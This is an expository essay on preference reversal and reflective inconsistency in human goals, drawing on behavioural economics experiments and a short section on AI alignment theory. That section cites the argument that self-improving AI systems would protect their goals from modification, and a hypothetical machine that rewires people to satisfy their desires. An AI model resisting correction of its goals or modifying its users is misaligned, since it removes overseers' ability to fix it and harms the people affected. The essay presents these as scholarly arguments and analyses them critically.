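# Reflective inconsistency and preference reversal in human goals

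## Two ways in which a person's goals can conflict

Preference reversal and reflective inconsistency are two ways a person's goals can conflict. In a preference reversal, a person's ranking of two options flips when the question is asked in a different form. In reflective inconsistency, a person has a desire that they condemn by their own values, whatever form the question takes. Psychologists and economists have mainly studied preference reversal, while philosophers have mainly studied desires that people would rather not have. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, draw on both literatures and do not always distinguish between them.

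Ruth, a fictional bookkeeper, has both faults. She can commute on an express train or a slower stopping train. According to a poster at her station, the express is on time on 90 days out of 100 and the stopping train on all 100. When she looks at the poster, she picks the express because it is nearly always on time and the journey is shorter. A notice at her office gives the same record as delays, with the express late on 10 days out of 100 and the stopping train on none. When she looks at the notice, she picks the stopping train.

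Ruth also has a sister who opened a shop last year, and Ruth wants the shop to fail. She knows roughly where the wish comes from (their mother praises the sister a lot), thinks the wish is mean, and would get rid of it if she could. Rewording does not help her here. She feels the same small hope, and the same shame about it, whether people talk about the shop closing or about it not surviving.

### Preference, utility, transitivity, invariance

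A person has a preference when they rank one option above another, and they show it in their choices or judgements. Ruth, offered tea or coffee, takes tea. Moral philosophers, decision theorists and economists analyse preferences in different ways, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, no single treatment yet serves them all. A desire is a pull towards some state of affairs, and a person can feel it without preferring that state overall. Ruth can want her sister's shop to fail and still prefer, all things considered, to lend her sister money when she asks for it.

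A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome always gets the higher number. For Ruth's drinks, we could assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water, or equally well 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters.

Such numbers exist only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes transitivity as necessary and essentially sufficient for a utility scale of this simple kind. It also gives the usual argument for transitivity, the "money pump". Suppose Ruth preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Holding a cup of tea, she would pay a penny to swap it for water, a penny to swap the water for coffee, and a penny to swap the coffee for tea, leaving her with the tea she started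 with and three pence less.

Invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions, and equivalent ways of asking, yield the same ranking, so Ruth should pick the same train from the poster as from the notice. Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would regard them as descriptions of the same problem, and the choices should then match "even without the benefit of such reflection". Reflection therefore has a part in both of Ruth's faults. She can use it to recognize that the poster and the notice describe the same timetable and, in the shop case, that she has a wish she ought not to have.

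These requirements are not equally essential. The standard theory of risky choice says that a rational person maximises expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, it rests on four substantive assumptions: cancellation, transitivity, dominance and invariance. Many theorists have rejected cancellation, which tells people to ignore any circumstance in which both options turn out the same. Some have given up transitivity, for example to make room for regret. Dominance (an option that is better in some circumstance and at least as good in all others should be chosen) and invariance seem essential. Theorists can weaken the theory to fit people who violate cancellation, but they cannot drop invariance and still claim to have a theory of rational choice, which is why a preference reversal counts as a fault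 rather than an unusual taste.

### A ranking that flips

Write x ≻<sub>d</sub> y for "the person ranks x above y when the question comes in form d". A preference reversal occurs when there are two equivalent forms, d and d′, such that

x ≻<sub>d</sub> y and y ≻<sub>d′</sub> x.

If d and d′ differ only in how they describe the options, as with Ruth's trains, the reversal is a framing effect. The definition also covers reversals between different ways of asking for a preference, such as asking a person to choose between two things and asking them to put a price on each.

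Economists use a similar notation. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, describes a framework by Bernheim and Rangel in which a choice situation has two parts: the set of options, and an "ancillary condition", meaning any feature of the presentation that may affect behaviour but that an outside evaluator regards as irrelevant. Their strictest ranking puts x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Applied to Ruth, it gives no ranking of the trains. This result is faithful to her choices, but other economists have pointed out the drawback that the more of a person's choices an observer collects, the fewer pairs of options the observer can rank.

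The effect is also large in choices about medical treatment. Tversky and Kahneman report a 1982 study in which McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky gave people statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read survival figures. Of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 having radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other respondents read the same figures stated as deaths, for example that 10 in 100 die during surgery or soon after it and none die during radiation. In the survival group, 18% of 217 people favoured radiation, compared with 44% of 336 in the mortality group. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as clinic patients.

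Each respondent read only one version, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26% of respondents would have answered differently had they read the other version, and each of them has a preference reversal as just defined.

### A desire that the person's own values condemn

For Ruth's other fault, let S be her goal system, that is, all her desires together with the standards by which she judges them. Let δ be one desire in S, and let S − δ be the same system without it. Ruth's higher-order ranking, written ≻<sub>H</sub>, ranks goal systems rather than trains or drinks. She is reflectively inconsistent when

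δ is in S, and S − δ ≻<sub>H</sub> S.

The ranking must depend on what she thinks of the desire itself. If someone offered Ruth a million pounds to lose her taste for tea, she would rank the system without that taste higher, but she would have nothing against liking tea.

Ruth's two attitudes are logically consistent because they have different objects. Out of envy, she prefers the shop's failure to its success. Her higher-order preference is for one way of being Ruth over another. She ranks no pair of options both ways, and a utility function can represent her preferences. It could assign 4 to "the shop thrives and Ruth has no envy", 3 to "the shop fails and Ruth has no envy", 2 to "the shop fails and Ruth envies", and 1 to "the shop thrives and Ruth envies". As long as she is envious, she hopes the shop fails (2 beats 1), but whatever happens to the shop, she would rather not be envious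 (4 beats 1, 3 beats 2). These preferences are transitive and don't depend on how the options are worded, so a money pump could not exploit her.

Ruth's goals are inconsistent because, taken together, they give her reason to change them. If she were offered a safe pill that removed the envy and left everything else alone, she would take it. A goal system like hers is unstable, and how long it lasts depends on whether she has the means to change it. She lacks what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In the method of that name, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry traces to Rawls, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they agree. Ruth could reach agreement either by losing the envy or by deciding that there is nothing wrong with it, and the formal definition does not specify which would be the improvement.

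People's goals are messier than the four numbers suggest. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about AI risk, grants that it is not hard to add "meta-utilities" to decision theory, which are numbers for how a person would prefer their utilities to change. But people's values can also change without such a calculation. Someone drives to the same grocery store a hundred times only for the groceries, then moves away and misses the drive. They have come to value a means for its own sake without ever considering whether they should.

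### Two tests

Two questions tell the faults apart. Does the conflict vanish when the description stays fixed? And does the person disown one of the desires?

A second experiment by Tversky and Kahneman illustrates the description test. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. Offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, 84% took the sure gain. Offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% took the gamble. The 73% who chose both the sure gain and the gamble on the loss ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is $10 better whether they win or lose, and people always choose it when they see the sums already added up. The conflict disappears if the problem is always presented that way. People who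 had chosen the worse pair were very surprised to learn of it, because they had thought both of their choices quite reasonable. They had no reason to be ashamed of wanting a sure gain or of wanting to avoid a sure loss.

The test shows that a conflict depends on how the options are described, but not which description to use. For the bets, that question is easy because one pair is better in every case. It is not easy for surgery and radiation, and a doctor who gives a patient only survival figures removes the inconsistency by deciding for the patient which description to use.

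We apply the disowning test by asking people about their own desires or watching what they do about them. The test is logically independent of the description test, as two more episodes from Ruth's life show.

She has two job offers. One pays £52,000 in a team where the average is £56,000, and the other pays £50,000 in a team where the average is £46,000. She prefers the first when the offer letters list the salaries and averages, but the second when they describe the same salaries as "£4,000 below the team average of £56,000" and "£4,000 above the team average of £46,000". The new wording makes her want to outrank the people around her, a desire she disowns much as she disowns the envy.

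Her goals also conflict on Sundays, when her father's visiting hours overlap with her choir. She wants to see him and to sing, and she is glad that she wants both.

| | Ruth disowns one of the desires | Ruth disowns neither desire |
|---|---|---|
| **The conflict vanishes when the description stays fixed** | The job offers: preference reversal, with a disowned desire behind it | The trains: preference reversal only |
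| **The conflict remains when the description stays fixed** | The sister's shop: reflective inconsistency only | The Sundays: neither fault, just too few hours |

A person can have either fault, both or neither, so we can't infer one from the other. The two may still be related in practice. The job offers suggest one way this could happen, since a change of wording can flip a ranking by triggering a desire that the person dislikes having. If the letters are standardised, the ranking no longer flips, but Ruth still has a low opinion of her wish to outrank people.

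Ferreira draws a similar distinction in welfare economics, where the problem is to decide which of a person's choices are good evidence of what is good for them. One option is to use the choices that stay the same across contexts. Ferreira instead proposes using "confirmed choices", those which people say they would want themselves to repeat. The two standards can give different results, as in Ferreira's example of a woman who picks an apple for next week but a chocolate bar when the week is up. Her choices differ between contexts, so the consistency standard doesn't settle which one counts as evidence. But if she later says that she would want herself to take the chocolate, that is her confirmed choice. We therefore can't assume that people always disown the more impulsive desire.

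Confirmed choices, however, differ somewhat from the disowning test because they start from behaviour. Ruth has never done anything to harm her sister's shop, so an observer with a full record of her choices would find no sign of envy to ask her about. Ferreira also concedes that framing can affect self-reports. Ruth says yes when asked whether she would like to be free of her envy, but she may well say no when asked whether she would give up the competitive streak that got her through her accountancy exams, although it is arguably the same trait. Her answers to the disowning test therefore have to pass the description test before anyone relies on them.

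### Reflection in alignment theory

Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea to alignment theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writing that "Any given human is inconsistent under reflection" and explaining that everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could. The remark supports a proposal that a very powerful AI should aim at what people would want if, among other things, they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky uses a separate word, "muddle", for plain self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain of wanting one if they did not.

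Later writers have been less careful to separate the two. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider a machine built to satisfy as many human desires as possible. They argue that it could do better by rewiring people to lie contentedly on the ground than by building them a utopia. Their first reason is that individual humans have incoherent preferences, which no possible world could satisfy. As part of their evidence, they cite *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman 1981), on how a change of frame reverses preferences. But such experiments record which option people pick, not which of their desires they would rather be without. They are good evidence that no single utility function fits people's choices, but no evidence that people want to be different. That difference matters considerably for a machine that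 might rewrite its users. A well-chosen timetable would resolve Ruth's conflict over trains, and her envy calls for a change in her that she would welcome. Neither conflict is a reason to make her content with lying on the ground.

The opposite of Ruth's condition is reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its goals when given the power to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky (2016) gives a version of the standard example in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Gandhi does not want to kill anyone, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to. He refuses because he foresees that he would kill people after taking it, and he judges that outcome by the values he has now. Knowing that he would be perfectly satisfied afterwards does not change his decision.

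Ruth reasons about her pill in the same way Gandhi reasons about his. She foresees what she would be like without the envy, judges it by her present values, and takes the pill. The two cases differ in whether the person's present values approve of their present desires. Stability is also a matter of degree, or at least varies from one desire to another. Ruth would refuse Gandhi's pill as firmly as he does, and the example shows only that Gandhi is stable about killing. He might still choose to change some of his other desires.

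A stable goal is not necessarily a good one. Yudkowsky compares Gandhi with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both would refuse a pill that changed their goals, and for the same reason. Omohundro (2008) had argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. If so, a machine with a bad goal will not correct it as it becomes more capable, as it would correct a false belief about physics. The false belief would hinder it in pursuing nearly any goal, whereas its own goal, however bizarre it looks from outside, does not hinder anything it is trying to do.

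In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano accepts this and distinguishes two responses. Designers could work out the right goals in advance and build a system that keeps them, or build one that defers to human judgement and adopts whatever people would endorse on reflection. Christiano finds deference more promising. It would work tolerably well for Ruth's envy, since she has a considered view of it and the system could ask her. On the trains she has no settled ranking to defer to, so her answer would depend on how the system worded the question.

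## Two bets that people choose one way and price the other

Ruth's ranking of the two trains flipped because two notices described the same timetable differently. A ranking can also flip when the description stays the same and only the way of asking changes. Psychologists first showed this with pairs of bets. People asked to pick one bet often take the safer one, but when they later put a price on each, they give the riskier one the higher price.

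The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used this pair among others:

- The safe bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
- The long shot: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

The expected value of a bet is the average result over many plays:

- The safe bet: (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) / 36 = $139 / 36 ≈ $3.86
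- The long shot: (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) / 36 = $138.50 / 36 ≈ $3.85

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, so a cautious person can reasonably take the safe bet and a bolder one the long shot. But suppose Ruth picks the safe bet, then says that the long shot is worth $5.50 to her and the safe bet $3.60. If those prices are right, she is indifferent between the long shot and $5.50, and between the safe bet and $3.60. Since she would rather have $5.50 than $3.60, she should prefer the long shot, but she chose the safe bet. She has violated what researchers call procedure invariance, the part of invariance that requires equivalent ways of asking to produce the same preference.

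### From an Oregon laboratory to a Las Vegas casino

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, produced the effect on purpose. In earlier work they had noticed that the odds mostly determined which bets people chose, while the sums of money mostly determined the prices people set. If one bet had good odds and the other had a big prize, people should therefore choose the first but set a higher price on the second. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes three experiments that tested this.

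In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each of six pairs, without real money. They picked the safe bet about half the time. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) gave the long shot the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference between the bets doesn't explain the reversals. The students had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others.

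The third experiment used real payoffs and extensive coaching. Fourteen students went through the choices three times, and the experimenters reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round, which was binding. To set prices, the experimenters used a procedure that rewards honesty. The student names a selling price, and a roulette wheel then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells at the offer. Otherwise, the student plays the bet. The stated price affects whether a sale happens but not how much the student receives for it. If a bet is worth $4 to Ruth and she asks $5.50, she may miss an offer of $5 that she would have preferred to the bet. If she asks $3, she may have to sell for $3.20. Six of the students still reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

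Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), published in a journal the following year, describes the results. Forty-four volunteers, seven of them dealers, completed 53 games, mostly with chips worth 5 cents. The biggest winner won $83.50 and the biggest loser lost $82.75. In the pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safe bet 229 times but priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They chose the long shot 255 times and priced the safe bet higher in only 25 of those cases.

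The casino game also included unfavourable bets, the mirror images of the favourable ones, which players would pay to avoid. These bets help to rule out the explanations that people ask high prices out of a bargaining habit or because they want to keep the bet and play it. Either motive would raise the price of the long shot. With unfavourable bets, this would make the predicted reversal less likely, because in that reversal players choose the long shot but price it as the worse bet. Players did this in 85 of the 112 cases where they had chosen the long shot. This count is less complete than the one for favourable bets because it leaves out 182 of 530 pairs, mostly those where players priced one bet positively and the other negatively.

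Grether and Plott wanted to show that preference reversals had no bearing on economics. They listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts and designed experiments to address them. They paid people according to their answers, allowed them to say that they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions in case the presence of psychologists made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% reversed without incentives and 70% with them. Slovic (1995), reviewing this research in *The Construction of Preference*, reports that Reilly put the money on the desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses, and found somewhat fewer reversals but still plenty.

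### Intransitive or mispriced

Ruth's three answers could conflict for two reasons. Her preferences might be intransitive, forming a circle even when she only chooses between options and never prices them. Or her prices might not match her choices, so that she says the long shot is worth $5.50 but would choose a smaller sum over it.

Slovic explains how Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) told these apart. They added a sum of cash as a third option and had people choose between the cash and each bet. They then looked at the people who had reversed and had priced one bet above the cash and the other below it. For Ruth, the sum could be $3.80, which is more than her price for the safe bet and less than her price for the long shot.

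| Long shot or $3.80? | Safe bet or $3.80? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the long shot | Takes the $3.80 | Intransitive choices: safe bet over long shot, long shot over cash, cash over safe bet |
| Takes the $3.80 | Takes the $3.80 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Takes the long shot | Takes the safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| Takes the $3.80 | Takes the safe bet | She did both |

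Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, while nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. "Overpricing" here only means setting a price above the amount the person would accept instead of the bet in a direct choice. Some economists had responded to earlier experiments with new theories of choice that drop transitivity, but on these figures such theories explain only a small part of the effect. The experiment shows where pricing and choosing disagree, but it cannot establish that choosing is the accurate method.

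### Anchors and scales

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people overprice long shots because, when setting a price, they start with the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough for everything else. Ruth starts at $4 for the safe bet and hardly needs to adjust. For the long shot she starts at $16 and should come down by about three-quarters, but it is hard to turn 11 chances in 36 into dollars, and she stops too early. When she chooses between the bets, she has no such starting point, since she can compare the odds and the prizes directly.

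The prices in the first experiment fit this well, averaging 7 cents below expected value for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots. In the second experiment, other students stated the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, and they did not overbid for the long shots and had fewer reversals. Across the 49 pairs of bets in that experiment, the ratio between the two prizes was correlated only with the bids, and the difference between the possible losses only with the choices. One student likewise said that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding.

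The compatibility hypothesis is more general. People give more weight to a feature when it comes in the same units as the answer they have to give, and a price and a prize are both in dollars. A simple formula shows how little the weight has to change. Ignore the possible losses, and score each bet as

ln(chance of winning) + w × ln(prize),

where w is the weight on the prize. The safe bet's chance of winning is 35/11, or about 3.2, times as good, and the long shot's prize is 4 times as big. The safe bet therefore scores higher as long as w is below ln 3.2 / ln 4, or about 0.83. If Ruth uses a weight of 0.7 when she chooses and 0.9 when she sets prices, her ranking flips.

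Slovic reports that in later experiments, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass instead of money, as expected if many reversals come from matching dollar prices to dollar prizes. Reversals also occur without risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. Schkade and Johnson recorded what people looked at on a computer screen and found that those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing than while choosing. Those who did not reverse showed little difference. Anchoring and compatibility can both explain reversals, since compatibility may lead people to anchor on the prize.

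### Random error

A more deflating possibility is that people know which bet they prefer and make mistakes in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic had considered this. Let p be the share of cases in which the person truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of a mistake in choosing, and s the probability of a mistake in pricing. We should then see the following shares:

- chooses the safe bet: p + r(1 − 2p)
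- prices the safe bet higher: p + s(1 − 2p)

If people do better than flipping a coin, r and s are below one half, and each observed share must lie between p and 50%, because errors pull a share towards 50% but never past it. In the first experiment, students chose the safe bet in 51% of cases, so p must be at least 51%. But they priced it higher in only 11.6% of cases, so p must also be at most 11.6%, which is impossible. Lichtenstein and Slovic reached this conclusion by solving the equations for p, which yielded only imaginary numbers in all three experiments.

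But errors can do more than one might expect. It follows from the same assumptions that

share of predicted reversals − share of opposite reversals = (1 − 2p)(r − s).

If most people truly prefer the long shot, and are more careless when choosing than when pricing, mistakes alone will produce mostly the predicted kind of reversal. The casino results for favourable bets nearly fit this explanation. Suppose that players truly preferred the safe bet in 14% of cases, never made a mistake in pricing, and chose wrongly 46% of the time. The predicted reversal should then occur in 40% of all cases and the opposite one in 6%. The actual figures were 38% and 5%. But an error rate of 46% means that players chose almost at random, which Lichtenstein and Slovic did not regard as a reasonable assumption.

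The main recent defence of the error account is *Preference Reversals* (2010), by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz. It reanalyses data from existing experiments and concludes that, contrary to the usual reading of Grether and Plott, incentives do matter, because they bring people's choices and prices closer together overall. Where the incentives gave people a reason to reveal their true values, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. The reversal rate alone therefore no longer proves that preferences are unstable. But the good fit is not quite as strong a result as it sounds, because the model set out above has three unknowns and an experiment of this kind yields only three independent proportions, so the model fits perfectly whenever the solution is a possible one. This makes its failure to fit the 1971 data more informative than a success would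 have been.

There is also direct evidence that at least some people did not choose at random. The students in the third experiment made each choice three times and were encouraged to change their minds, yet most still showed the reversal. Collins and James (2015) attribute the reversals to both random choice and the form of the answer, which seems the most plausible position. Errors probably explain many of the reversals among people with money at stake, but the experiments that changed the units are hard to explain without some effect of the question itself.

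### The money pump

If a person stands by all three answers, someone else can take money from them indefinitely. Lichtenstein tried this on a student in an interview after the third experiment, and she and Slovic made an edited transcript available. The bets were Grether and Plott's pair, in points instead of dollars (400 points for winning the safe bet, 1,600 for the long shot). The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Lichtenstein started with both bets, and the student had some points.

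1. She sells him the long shot for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He would rather have the safe bet, so she lets him swap the long shot for it.
3. She buys the safe bet back for 401 points, one more than he asked.

She now has both bets back, along with 149 of his points, and can start over. After the second step, the student saw what was happening and said, "I'm losing money."

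Unlike the circle of tea, coffee and water, this money pump relies on both choices and stated prices, and it can fail. Most people who reverse their preference have overpriced the long shot, and Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that such people take the cash when they choose between the bet and a sum somewhat below their stated price. They might well refuse the first trade if it were offered as a choice. The pump works best on someone who feels bound by the price they named.

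Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Once they understood the inconsistency, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

Other experimenters imposed the losses that the interviews had only described. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, put people through trades that exploited the mismatch between their prices and their choices, and still observed reversals. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, eliminated the reversals, as did Cox and Grether. According to Slovic, eliminating them took market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.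 In one repeated auction, people reversed as usual in the first round, but after five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices.

The pump penalises the mismatch between choices and prices, and a victim can stop the losses by changing either one. The student with the 550-point price could have lowered it below 400 or chosen the long shot, and someone who only wanted the losses to stop would do whichever was easier. Repairing the mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily show that people discover what they want once mistakes become expensive, though defenders of stable preferences can read it that way. In ordinary life, few traders know all our prices and choices and come back to exploit them. Lichtenstein and Slovic made a similar point in 1971, arguing that people use rough pricing methods because these save effort and usually give decent results in a world that isn't designed to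 take advantage of them. The experiments cannot settle whether people are nonetheless obliged to be consistent.

### Is there a preference before the question?

Slovic concludes from twenty-five years of these experiments that people often construct their preferences in the course of answering. In a story he borrows from Tversky and Thaler, one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third, at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. In such cases people have no ready-made ranking to consult. They start from an anchor, go by the most important feature, or look for a reason they could defend, and different questions prompt different methods.

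Some of his evidence comes from far outside gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. In a straight choice, 67% of people took it. Others saw the same problem with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the life-saving programme in only 4% of cases. People seem to choose by the feature that matters most, here the number of lives, and to weigh the features against each other only when they have to produce a number. Random error has no chance of closing this gap, because by the reasoning above, 67% and 4% would require a true share of at least 67% and of at most 4%. (The problem was hypothetical, however, so it doesn't refute a claim about people with incentives to answer truthfully.)

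If Slovic is right, the people who ask the questions are partly responsible for the answers. Economists often estimate what a wetland is worth by asking the public how much they would pay to protect it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic advised these economists to act as architects who help people build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean had a similar worry about informed consent. A doctor who explains the options may help create the preference that the patient then expresses, and has to do so without dominating the patient.

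One reply is that people may have a stable ranking of the bets, which the dollar scale distorts. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz take roughly this view, which they call "noisy maximization" in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (2012). Slovic himself compares choosing to weighing two objects on a pan balance, and pricing to weighing each on a sliding scale. These methods agree for physical objects, and if they didn't, we would suspect one of the instruments long before we concluded that the objects had no weight. The comparison has a weak point, though, because we can check a suspect scale against a standard weight, and no one has an equivalent for preferences. We could use careful choices as the standard, or prices after five rounds of auction, but we would be deciding for ourselves which answer counts.

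The thesis that people construct their preferences is also easy to overstate. People in these experiments still preferred winning money to losing it, but the bets were designed to have nearly equal expected values, so a slight shift in weight was enough to reverse the ranking. If the long shot's prize were $160, hardly anyone would choose the safe bet. People can have stable attitudes that decide most questions and leave the close ones open. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, distinguishes between the background attitudes that a person carries from one decision to the next and the "deliberative judgments" that the person uses in a particular decision. He cites a study in which students imagined two job offers, one paying $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and the other $36,500 with 5. Most chose the higher salary. But when they filled in the salary that would make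 up for the lost holiday, most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with the longer holiday. They surely wanted both money and free time before anyone asked, but they may not have had a rate of exchange between the two.

### Nothing to disown but the mismatch

The student in the transcript had half an hour to reflect on his answers while an expert pressed him to change them. He agreed that there was something odd about them and said "my reasoning process isn't so good", but by the end of the transcript he had changed neither his price nor his choice. He had considered lowering his price for the long shot to 399 points, which wasn't what the bet was worth to him, or choosing the long shot, even though he would be happier with the safe bet.

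He never said that he was ashamed of liking a near-certain win, or that he wished big prizes attracted him less. Neither liking conflicted with his higher-order values, the standards by which he judged his own desires, and he would not think himself improved by losing either one. At most he would rather be someone whose prices and choices agreed, but that wish gives him no reason to change one answer rather than the other. Ruth's envy is different because she knows exactly which part of herself she would remove. Another student in the same experiment did not even mind the mismatch. He explained that he had used two different models and wouldn't change them, because both were sound enough for betting.

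There are probably exceptions. A man who has gambled away his savings may well disown his taste for long shots, and he may also price them too highly. Another possible exception comes from a study by Irwin and colleagues, described by Slovic, in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each. The researchers predicted that people would tend to choose the air, because the reasons for it are nobler, but put the higher price on the computer, and 41% did so. On seeing both answers side by side, some of those people might be embarrassed by the price and stand by the choice. Others might admit that they had picked the air because it sounded better, and that they really wanted the computer.

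## Choices that people revise when shown the rule they broke

The student in Lichtenstein's interview agreed that his prices and choices conflicted but had no view about which to give up. When other people are shown a rule that their choices broke, some change the choices and others decide that they never accepted the rule. Two famous problems in the study of choice involve rules that differ in how widely people accept them.

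### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease, which is expected to kill 600 people. Officials can adopt one of two programmes. One group of 152 people read these descriptions:

- With the first programme, 200 people will be saved.
- With the second, there is a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 probability that nobody will be saved.

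Another group of 155 people read these:

- With the first programme, 400 people will die.
- With the second, there is a 1/3 probability that nobody will die and a 2/3 probability that 600 people will die.

Since all 600 people either live or die, the descriptions match:

| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 200 live, 400 die | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
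| Chosen when described as lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Chosen when described as deaths | 22% | 78% |

On average, 200 people survive under either programme, so someone could reasonably prefer either one. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently had they read the other version. The two versions are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. A reader who takes it to mean at least 200 is comparing different programmes and hasn't violated invariance.

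Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that people were typically puzzled when they saw that they had answered the two versions of the problem differently. Even after rereading it, they still wanted the certain programme in one version and the risky programme in the other, but they also wanted to give the same answer to both. They accepted the rule they had broken, but it didn't determine which answer they should change.

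### Allais's two questions

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of questions that test a more controversial rule. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) gives the amounts in francs. The first question is a choice between:

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: 500 million with a probability of 10%, 100 million with a probability of 89%, and otherwise nothing.

The second is a choice between:

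- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. With A they are certain to be rich, and they see no reason to risk that. In the second question they will probably get nothing anyway, and the chances of winning are almost the same, so they go for the bigger prize.

The conflict is easier to see if the prizes depend on a draw from 100 numbered tickets, an arrangement that *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses to explain the problem:

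| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 500 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Weber's *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes the second pair as the first pair with a common consequence removed, the 89% chance of the middle prize.

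The rule that A and D break together is the independence axiom. If a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, then they must also prefer a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r:

p ≻ q implies λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r,

where λ is a probability above zero. Let p be 100 million for certain, let q be a 10/11 chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing, and set λ = 0.11. Then A is p mixed with an 89% chance of 100 million, and B is q mixed with the same. C is p mixed with an 89% chance of nothing, and D is q mixed with the same. So someone who obeys the axiom prefers A to B only if they prefer p to q, and prefers D to C only if they prefer q to p. They can't do both.

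Expected utility theory gives the same result. If u is the person's utility function, then

- A ≻ B requires 0.11 u(100 million) > 0.10 u(500 million) + 0.01 u(0)
- D ≻ C requires 0.11 u(100 million) < 0.10 u(500 million) + 0.01 u(0)

No function u satisfies both lines, however cautious or greedy the person is.

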